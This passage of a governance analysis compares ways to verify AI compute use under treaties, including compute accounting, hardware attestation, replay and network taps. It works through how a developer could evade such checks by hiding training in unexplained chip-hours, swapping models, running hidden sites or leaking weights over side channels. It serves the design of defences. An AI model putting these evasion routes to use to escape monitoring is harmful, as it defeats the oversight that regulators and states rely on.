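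Under that rule, the verifier can't close the quarter yet. Suppose the developer then produces records of jobs that crashed before issuing receipts, and replay confirms that these jobs used 0.3 million chip-hours. The remaining 0.5 million unexplained chip-hours could bring M to only 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the verifier closes the quarter and carries those chip-hours forward. Roughly 50,000 more unexplained chip-hours in the next quarter would prevent the verifier from closing it.

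An honest developer would struggle to work within such a small margin. It could gain a larger one by keeping M's weights encrypted so that only chips that issue receipts can load them, which Petrie and colleagues' design would allow. The developer could then no longer use the unexplained hours to build on M.

The replayed sample can be small. Cankaya calculates in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, that if 3,000 random checks all succeed, a verifier can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the records are false, however large the fleet is. Rerunning 3,000 requests of 1,000 tokens each through M would take less than one chip-hour at 20% utilisation. The verifier should make each request's chance of selection proportional to its compute, because otherwise a developer could put all its false claims into a few very large jobs. If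 every check in such a sample succeeds, the verifier can be 95% confident that false receipts cover at most about 36,000 of the 36 million inference chip-hours.

An error in the assumed utilisation matters much more because it could hide millions of chip-hours. Replay may help here as well. To repeat a calculation exactly, the verifier must know how many requests the chips processed together and how the developer split the model across them, and both details also affect how efficiently the chips ran. Cankaya expects that replay could measure how busy the chips' calculating units were, but doesn't estimate how much this would reduce the error.

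### How much detail the receipts need

Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every forward pass (a single run of a model's calculation). A simpler ledger might record only each model's total training FLOP, or the shares of compute used for training and inference, but Cankaya expects that such totals would not be enough against covert development or deployment.

Rival states might agree on rules that compute totals alone cannot verify. Cankaya's examples include requiring approval for every model before use, even inside a company, and banning approved models from certain tasks, such as covert influence campaigns. An approved model that writes propaganda uses the same compute as one that writes advertisements, so neither total would change. The fine-tuned copy of M would also have left both totals almost unchanged.

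The claim is convincing for rules about which models run and what they do. A rule that only limits training compute needs less, because it can be checked against a total, although the verifier still has to confirm the work behind that total. Recording every forward pass would let a verifier use old records to check compliance with future rules, but it would also give the system access to far more sensitive data.

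### Three designs

The closest proposal to the ledger is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues describe in a report commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency. A flexHEG is a tamper-proof enclosure that holds one or more AI chips and a separate "guarantee processor", through which all data and instructions pass. The processor counts the operations that go into each intermediate result and signs a receipt, which travels with the result to the next device. It can also confirm that a chip was idle. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases the private key that signs its receipts.

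The guarantee processor's design would be open so rival states could inspect it. Early versions might instead combine existing confidential computing with a custom network card for each server, protected by locks, seals and cameras. Petrie and colleagues expect governments would have to treat these versions as temporary, because nobody would have supervised the chips' manufacture on behalf of other states.

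Cankaya's design assumes that rival states will never trust the same complex chip, and it works on AI hardware that already exists. It follows a request to M like this:

1. Network taps hash all the traffic that enters and leaves a group of perhaps a few hundred chips. The taps can't tell which bytes belong to the request.
2. An optical splitter sends the same hashes to the developer and the verifier. The developer recomputes them to confirm that the taps sent nothing else.
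3. The developer keeps the original data and writes a manifest that says which hashes belong to which job.
4. The verifier picks hashes at random, and the developer puts the matching data into a sealed evaluation room in its own building.
5. The room contains three small clusters. The developer trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each reruns the job and checks it against the rules.
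6. The result leaves the room only if all three agree.

Both sides must be able to inspect the optical splitters and one-way links, but these contain no software. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together.

Cankaya's system relies more on explaining traffic than on adding up chip-hours. A hidden job is of little use unless its results can leave the building, so the verifier tries to account for all data that leaves. The developer might send data out by radio or along power lines, and Cankaya aims to keep such leaks below kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, sending out M's 200 GB of weights would take about 50 years. But the same leak could carry roughly 30 tokens of text per second, so the limit is much better at keeping a secretly trained model's weights in the building than at stopping someone outside from using the model for short answers.

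Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a broader plan in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's report *Verification for International AI Governance*. Hardware in each data centre would produce cryptographic commitments to the data, code and model weights in use. The developer would later reveal the data inside a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured, where software would check it against the commitments and the rules. The commitments could come from confidential computing on the AI chips or from new devices in the network. Using both would give the verifier two records that depend on different suppliers.

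| | Petrie and colleagues | Cankaya | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system logs | Operations and data behind each result | Hashes of all traffic crossing a boundary | Commitments to data, code and weights |
| Who holds the data | The developer; the verifier may see only a combined claim | The developer; samples enter a sealed room on its site | The developer, until it reveals data in the neutral centre |
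| What someone must build | Enclosures and guarantee processors for the AI chips | Taps, optical links, evaluation rooms and shielding | Verification devices and the neutral centre |
| Expected time | Several years for high security and advanced protocols | Weeks or months to deploy | A few years with serious effort; perhaps several months for devices off the chip |

The times in the table are not equivalent. Cankaya's "weeks or months" is a design requirement, not a forecast, and some parts of the design don't exist yet. For example, Cankaya thinks a treaty would need a fixed, software-free filter to remove hidden messages from network traffic, and nobody has built one. Harack and colleagues also say that many questions about the cost and difficulty of the network version of their plan remain unanswered. All three designs are still proposals, and none comes with a test on a working data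 centre.

### Secrets and the cost of replay

Developers may object that a ledger puts their most valuable secrets in one place. Even a bare receipt reveals commercial information, such as how many of M's tokens were sold and how efficiently the chips ran. Petrie and colleagues answer that devices can combine receipts until only a general claim is left, such as "below the limit". They suggest that if software can't check a claim, the verifier's representative could read the detailed receipts in a controlled room and take away only what they remember.

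Cankaya goes further and assumes that the verifier's own equipment may be designed to steal data. The taps don't send timestamps, because the last digits could carry a hidden message. A malicious device could still leak one bit each time it deliberately failed, so both sides would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

Where to run the checks is harder to decide. A neutral data centre leaves only one site to protect, but sensitive data has to be sent there. Cankaya's evaluation rooms keep the data in the developer's building, but every building needs a room that leaks almost nothing. An on-site room seems better for M's developer, which has only 20,000 chips, but a company with dozens of sites would have many more rooms to guard.

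Exact replay also adds overhead, though for inference it may be small. According to Cankaya, the developer must record the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how it split the model across chips, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number. The verifier can then reproduce the rounding on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a model of 4 billion parameters, using software not yet optimised for speed. For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimate of 1.6% to 8.2% extra compute is a better guide to the overhead.

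Storing the text would be cheap. At four bytes per token, a quarter of M's answers would fill about 520 TB. But the taps also record all the other traffic, and Cankaya assumes in the cost estimate that the total is at most a hundred times the customers' traffic. Nobody has published detailed enough data on the traffic in and out of an AI data centre to confirm this, and Cankaya lists it as an open question.

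Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the evaluation rooms. Cankaya calculates from zkLLM's measured speed on a 13-billion-parameter model that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests were false.

### Non-AI work and false alarms

Some of the developer's chips might run weather simulations all quarter. A ledger can include this work, because a receipt can identify any program and a trusted cluster can rerun it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a company running only simulations could combine its receipts into one statement that its chips did no AI work that month. Regulators could also sign common simulation programs as safe in advance.

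This reply works well for standard programs but less well for secret or unusual ones. A program could run a real simulation and train a model at the same time, so the verifier would have to examine the code as well as the result. Baker and colleagues also suggest asking whether the declared work makes sense for the company. For example, a verifier would have reason to investigate an AI developer that claimed to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather forecasts.

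False alarms are a more serious problem, because a failed check doesn't show what caused it. Cankaya notes that a mismatch could come from cheating, a flaw in the checking software or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. The ledger won't deter cheats who can blame every mismatch on faulty equipment, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation.

Separating the types of failure is part of the remedy. In Cankaya's system, a developer that can't produce the data behind a hash fails the check outright. If the developer produces the data but replay gives a different result, the cause could be a false record or a technical fault. If the three clusters produce different results, the problem may be in the evaluation room. Cankaya also wants tests before deployment to learn which faults are common, and an agreed series of investigations that ends by attributing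 the failure to either error or deliberate cheating. But the draft doesn't specify what those investigations would involve, and two rival states could easily disagree about them.

### Who controls the ledger

Whoever runs the ledger would know a great deal about the AI industry and might be able to stop parts of it. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling compute would have "significant potential for abuse". A flexHEG can enforce rules as well as check them. It could refuse to run a training job above a limit, or stop working when its licence expires, which would let whoever issues licences shut the hardware down remotely.

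Petrie and colleagues propose safeguards. Every rule could require approval from several major states. Chips could keep a basic set of permitted uses that no authority can withdraw, such as small jobs or models already known to be safe. A state could also use flexHEGs only to verify claims, with no power to block anything. Petrie and colleagues argue that this last arrangement would give states no new coercive power.

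That argument holds for the devices but not for the ledger as a whole. The verifier decides which models enter the register and how large a remainder is acceptable. If the law forbids unregistered models, the verifier could stop M's developer from serving it by refusing to register it, even though every chip still worked. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that devices might have to install new firmware about every three months to keep running. Whoever signs the firmware could then disable the chips by withholding it.

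Baker and colleagues recommend limiting verification to large-scale work and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Limiting the scope would protect small companies and researchers, but M's developer would still be subject to verification and would need a right to appeal the verifier's decisions. None of the technical designs can provide that right.

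## Which AI systems each approach covers and which escape both

The joint ledger covers the developer's declared chips, the models in the register and the rules written for them. A dangerous system can fall outside any of these. The table below shows, for eight cases, whether each approach would reveal the problem if it worked as designed. "Attestation" here includes any checkable evidence of which weights produced an answer, whether from a signed report, replay or a cryptographic proof.

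| Case | Attestation alone | Accounting alone | Both | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other weights served under M's name | Yes | Only if the other model is much larger | Yes | Evidence tied to each answer |
| Undeclared training run on declared chips | No | Yes, if it exceeds the remainder | Yes, if it exceeds the remainder | Accurate meters and utilisation figures |
| Internal model with no public interface | No | Its training, but probably not its use | Yes, if internal jobs need receipts | Chips that can't work without issuing receipts |
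| Undeclared data centre | No | No | No | A register of chips, or an informant |
| A few chips running a dangerous model | No | No | Only if the weights can't leave chips that issue receipts | Encryption of the weights |
| Open weights run by third parties | Only on hosts that offer it | No | Only on hosts that take part | Who runs the model |
| Capable model trained below the compute line | Identifies the model | Confirms the low compute | No | A capability test |
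| M's weights with better tools or more inference | Only if the tools are in the measured code | No | Partly | Records of tools and of compute per task |

In the last three cases, everyone may be obeying the rules.

### Swapped models, hidden training and internal use

Attestation is the right tool for detecting a swapped model, because the weights that produced the answer don't match M's registered hash. Accounting misses a swap to a smaller model or a fine-tuned copy, but it could catch a swap to a larger one. Suppose the developer answers 1% of M's traffic with a secret model that has ten times as many active parameters. At the same utilisation, those answers take 3.6 million chip-hours, but the verifier counts only 0.36 million. The extra 3.24 million would more than double the 2.2 million chip-hours that the compute account left unexplained.

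Accounting is almost enough on its own to detect an undeclared training run. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation takes 28 million chip-hours, which is almost two-thirds of what the developer's chips supply in a quarter and too much to hide if only 5% of chip-hours are left unaccounted for.

The result is less certain if several operators cooperate. Ten operators with accounts like this one could together hide 4 × 10^25 FLOP of training per quarter, although each account would rule out a run above the European threshold. The verifier therefore has to add up remainders across operators. Scher and Thiergart expect a ban on large runs to push violators towards this kind of distributed training, even if they would otherwise use a few big data centres. They suggest that sites with as few as 5,000 chips might need monitoring.

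An internal model is much easier to detect during training than afterwards. Suppose the model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP has 2.5 × 10^11 active parameters, and 500 employees each use a million tokens a day. Their use over 90 days would take about 31,000 chip-hours at 20% utilisation, less than 0.1% of the supply. If the developer trained the model before the accounts began, or copied the weights from another site, the account would probably never reveal the model. Receipts would reveal it if internal jobs also had to produce them.

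Developers already use models internally, including OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model and Anthropic's Mythos. Ansari cites a legal analysis by Pistillo which concludes that the EU AI Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how to apply the duties at the level of inference. Outsiders can't count on noticing an internal model's effects. Baker and colleagues point out that its economic or scientific impact might appear late if the developer uses it mainly for its own AI research.

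### Hidden sites and small deployments

Neither approach can examine chips that the verifier doesn't know exist. Finding them takes a chip register, inspections or people willing to report them. A technical alternative is to design every AI chip to stop working without a current licence, so that a hidden cluster soon becomes useless. But Baker and colleagues regard this as only partly independent of the other methods, because someone would first have to find the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters that lack the feature, probably with the same inspections and satellite images.

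A small deployment can also escape because its compute use is too small to distinguish from measurement error. One server with eight chips could run M all quarter using about 17,000 chip-hours, or 0.04% of the developer's supply. At 20% utilisation, it would still produce 62 billion tokens, which is small for a commercial service but would be a great deal of help to a team planning cyberattacks.

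Among the methods they review, Baker and colleagues think that only network taps and security features in the chips might cover small-scale use. Both can access the chips' code and data directly, so they might confirm that a model's weights stay encrypted and that only other monitored chips can decrypt them. Power meters are too imprecise, and a deployment this small needs too few people for whistleblowers to be reliable. Scher and Thiergart likewise suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. The model could then be used only where the verifier can observe it.

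This protection ends if anyone steals the weights. It also has to start before the developer makes unprotected copies, because a later rule can't show that no such copies exist.

### Open weights

If M's developer publishes the weights, M becomes easier to identify in one way, because anyone can compute the hash and a commercial host can prove that it serves those exact weights. But a user can also run M at home or in a private data centre without proving to anyone which model is running. M's weights take up 50 GB when rounded to 4 bits, so they fit on a single H100.

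A user can also fine-tune M to remove its safety training, which gives the model a hash that no register contains. Ansari distinguishes safeguards in the weights, which fine-tuning can remove, from safeguards that the service runs separately, such as a filter or a limit on requests. The separate safeguards remain in place after fine-tuning on a commercial host, but a user who runs the model privately can leave them out.

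To cover private use, Ansari relies instead on governing the chips. That could work for high-end chips in data centres, but extending it to every computer that can run a small model would be far more intrusive. This is partly why Baker and colleagues leave small-scale use out of their framework.

How much this gap matters depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Ansari describes open models as converging on the frontier and says the most capable one was trained with several orders of magnitude less compute than 10^25 FLOP. That compute claim is hard to accept because it implies roughly 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, about what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters, while Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the open Llama 3.1 405B. The convergence claim may still be right, since it doesn't depend on that figure.

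If open models trailed closed ones by a year, controls on a dangerous closed model would delay wide access to the same ability by about a year, which could be enough time to prepare defences. Baker and colleagues see the main long-run role of verification as overseeing the most advanced models so that others can understand new abilities and defend against them before they spread. States that need more time could also limit chip manufacturing and perhaps expensive experiments on new algorithms, though Baker and colleagues call this option costly.

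### Capable models below the compute line

Better training methods can make a model dangerous while its training compute stays below the threshold. According to Ansari, the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year on the most demanding benchmarks. This figure comes from Ansari's earlier paper on hardware governance, and the true rate probably varies between abilities. If that rate held for M, 9 × 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP a year earlier. The verifier could confirm M's weights and compute total without finding anything wrong.

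The same trend makes hidden training more dangerous. The 2.2 million unexplained chip-hours could deliver 4 × 10^24 FLOP. After a year of progress, that would be enough to match a model that had needed 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An amount of unexplained compute that was safe when the regulator set its limit would then be enough to train a model as capable as those the threshold was meant to catch.

Ansari also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways around a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute at inference. The ledger would help with the first three if every earlier model were in the register, since the verifier could add the earlier model's compute to the new total. If a developer starts from an open model trained elsewhere, the verifier may have no verified figure to add.

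Distillation is harder to catch because European rules exclude the parent model's training compute. If M's developer had trained the parent on its own chips, the ledger would at least record the parent. But the developer could instead buy a trillion tokens of answers from another company's model and train M on them, which takes only 6 × 10^23 FLOP if M has 10^11 active parameters. The parent would then appear in the other company's account, and the two sets of records would look unrelated unless the verifier knew where the training text came from.

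The remedy for all these models is an attested capability test. Accounting helps less, but it can narrow the search for other models that need testing.

### Unchanged weights with greater ability

Better tools or more attempts can raise M's ability without changing its hash or training compute. If the tools run on the customer's computer, attestation of M's server doesn't cover them.

The extra inference may be too small to see in the account. Making 50 attempts at each of a thousand tasks, with 100,000 tokens per attempt, would take about 1,400 chip-hours. A regulator would learn more from the service's records of how much each customer used M than from the data centre's power meters.

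Ansari argues that if developers can replace training compute with inference compute, a rule covering only training pushes work into inference. Under a rule covering only inference, developers can move the work back into fine-tuning. Ansari therefore expects evidence from the hardware to become more important, because both stages have to run on chips. The argument is sound for large workloads, but a customer's thousand tasks would still be hard to pick out from the millions of ordinary requests on the same chips. The hardware record would show that M ran, but not what the customer was doing with it, which the verifier would also need to know.

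### Separate routes and shared failures

Attestation and accounting complement each other when they fail for different reasons. A signed receipt from one chip doesn't rule out work on another, and an inspector can't use a power meter to distinguish a model from its fine-tuned copy. But using both doesn't make a regime strong if a violator can choose a method that neither covers well.

Under Baker and colleagues' weakest-link rule, a verification regime is only as effective as its least protected subgoal. If it detects a swapped model with probability 0.9 and a hidden data centre with probability 0.6, a careful developer trying to evade detection will build a hidden data centre, so raising the first probability to 0.99 does not make the regime more effective.

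The same two probabilities give a much better result when both checks guard the same route. If they are independent, the developer escapes only when both fail:

p = 1 − (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.6) = 0.96

| Arrangement | Chance of catching the developer |
|---|---|
| Checks of 0.9 and 0.6 on separate routes | 0.6 |
| The stronger check improved to 0.99 | 0.6 |
| Both original checks on the same route, independent | 0.96 |
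| Both original checks on the same route, with a shared weakness | As low as 0.9 |

The last row shows the danger for a ledger. If the stronger check fails only when the developer has stolen a chip's signing key, and the weaker check also fails whenever that happens, then the weaker check catches nothing that the stronger one misses.

The weakest-link rule is an approximation. Secret data centres are expensive, so a developer might use declared chips even if that is more likely to be detected. It might also split the hidden work between the two. If the half on declared chips has a 0.3 chance of detection and the half at a secret site has a 0.2 chance, the chance of detecting at least one half is 0.44, which is lower than if all the work were done in either place. With other numbers, splitting the work would make detection more likely.

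Repeating a check helps only if its errors are independent. If they are, four quarterly checks that each have a 60% chance of detecting a hidden site have a 97% chance of detecting it at least once. But if the site escapes because its chips were never registered, inspectors who use the same register will probably miss it every quarter.

Such shared weaknesses can arise in several parts of the ledger:

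- *Chips.* The developer's chips run the work and also sign the receipts. A flaw in their security could produce false receipts and false activity counts together. If those chips also report their own location, the flaw could help to hide a data centre as well.
- *Meters.* Suppose a hidden cable supplies a fifth of the developer's chips, so that they look idle. About 8.6 million chip-hours disappear from the account, enough for 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training. A classifier that uses the same meters would miss the training too.
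- *Declarations.* Both approaches start from the developer's list of chips, and replay starts from its list of jobs. Something missing from either list may never reach the checks that would have exposed it.

The trusted cluster can also be compromised if it uses the same type of chip as the developer. The verifier may want the same type to repeat a calculation exactly, but a manufacturer helping the developer could have built a hidden function into all of those chips. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the developer's code to run on chips the verifier trusts, and checking whether physical measurements of the suspect chips match a model of how they should behave. The verifier could also simulate the suspect chips in software, but one expert they interviewed estimated that this would take about 10,000 times as much computation as the original calculation, so the verifier could check only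 tiny samples this way.

As a broader solution, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each able in principle to check all four of their subgoals. The layers use security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. An engineer could still report a secret data centre even if the chips had a flaw. Staff can also expose attempts to defeat the other layers, because tampering with millions of chips or altering a chip's design usually involves many people.

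The layers are largely but not fully independent. Sensors and network taps may depend on the same trusted cluster to analyse their data. Whistleblowing and interviews would both be less effective if AI systems replaced most of the engineers, because the remaining sources would mainly be the people who build and maintain data centres.

### What is ready for commercial services

Closing the remaining gaps requires tracking how people use models after training. Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy covers twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference, and rates how close each is to use. Fifteen already exist in some form in commercial products. Two are roughly two to three years away, and two need perhaps five to ten years of research. One, measuring the energy used by each request, is speculative.

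A high rating means that a working product exists, not that it would convince a regulator. Ansari therefore also rates each mechanism against different adversaries and for different kinds of regime. The table gives nine examples:

| Mechanism | Readiness | Against a state that runs its own servers | For a domestic regulator | For an agreement between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records for each request | Available | Inadequate | Main tool | Supporting |
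| Customer identity and request tracing | Available | Inadequate | Main tool | Supporting |
| Limits on each customer's use | Available | Partial | Main tool | Supporting |
| Signed records of a model's tool calls | Available | Partial | Supporting | Main tool |
| Reports of capability tests | Available, but unsigned | Inadequate | Supporting | Main tool |
| Hardware attestation of inference | Near-term | Partial | Supporting | Main tool |
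| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Needs research | Inadequate | Irrelevant for now | Supporting |
| Hardware certificate for each answer | Needs research | Inadequate | Irrelevant for now | Supporting |
| Energy measurement for each request | Speculative | Inadequate | Irrelevant for now | Irrelevant for now |

Closed models on large commercial services are the easiest to cover because the services already count tokens, identify paying customers and limit how much each can use. These records could identify the customer who gives M 50 attempts at every task, which neither M's hash nor the data centre's meters would do. They could also become a form of surveillance, since they cover individual users as well as developers. Ansari notes that privacy law hasn't settled how closely a regulator could monitor requests.

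Open models on commercial hosts are nearly as easy to cover. The host sees every request and can apply its own filters, even to another company's model. Google's cloud service, for example, checks images sent to Anthropic's models for suspected child abuse material, in addition to Anthropic's own safeguards. Cooperative companies could use much the same technology on their internal models, but they would have to apply it to their own staff.

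Attestation may be closer than the taxonomy suggests. Ansari rates it near-term because the four large providers in the sample don't offer it through their model services, although some sell the underlying technology. Cohere, which isn't in the sample, already sells attested inference. The provider documents date from May 2026, so the ratings don't reflect FlashProve, but Ansari's judgement that proofs aren't ready for routine use still looks right, given how much extra computing they need.

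The ratings are rough. A second person checked the readiness of seven mechanisms and agreed exactly on five, but nobody independently checked the ratings for adversaries or regimes. Some of these unchecked ratings are debatable. For example, Ansari gives partial credit to limits on customer use against a state that runs its own servers, arguing that the state must still use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. But a state that builds its own large service would set its own limits.

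### Cooperative companies and rival states

If a model's developer and its cloud provider are in a regulator's territory, the regulator can already demand usage records, require attestation and punish false answers. It can also compare evidence from the developer, the cloud provider and the chip vendor, which have different interests. The regulator's power is much weaker if the developer moves the model to servers abroad, or if users run the weights themselves.

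An agreement between rival states can't rely on those different interests. Baker and colleagues consider the possibility that a government might direct chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users to deceive a foreign verifier together. Such coordination would undermine most of the commercial tools. None of Ansari's twenty mechanisms is adequate against a state that runs its own service, and only three offer partial protection.

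An agreement has one advantage over a domestic regulator, which is that states could create a shared authority to check attestations and test results, so that each country would recognise the other's evidence. Ansari therefore gives verification tools a larger role in agreements and customer controls a larger role in domestic law. But a shared authority can only check the evidence it receives, so it needs some protection against a state that falsifies evidence at the source.

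Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. They expect most of the technical methods they review to need years of research, but inspectors could count chips, install cameras and restrict connections before secure chips or zero-knowledge proofs are ready. This substitution depends on political will, because a state that refuses remote checks as too intrusive may object even more strongly to foreign inspectors.

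National intelligence agencies don't need this permission. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies. Countries with weaker intelligence services might rely on larger rivals to watch each other, but they would struggle to confirm an accusation themselves, particularly if the accuser wouldn't reveal its sources.

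Rival states also need a way to decide who is responsible for a violation. If inspectors found an undeclared model in a private data centre, the host government might blame the company. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice. A failure to report could count as evidence that the provider or government was involved. The rule would work better for a training run that occupied thousands of chips than for a few employees using an unregistered copy of M.

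An agreement that began before the technical methods were ready would therefore depend mainly on inspectors, informants and intelligence. These would have a reasonable chance of finding a large secret project, but would be much less useful for confirming that a rival's public service was running, on a given day, the version of M its evaluators had tested.
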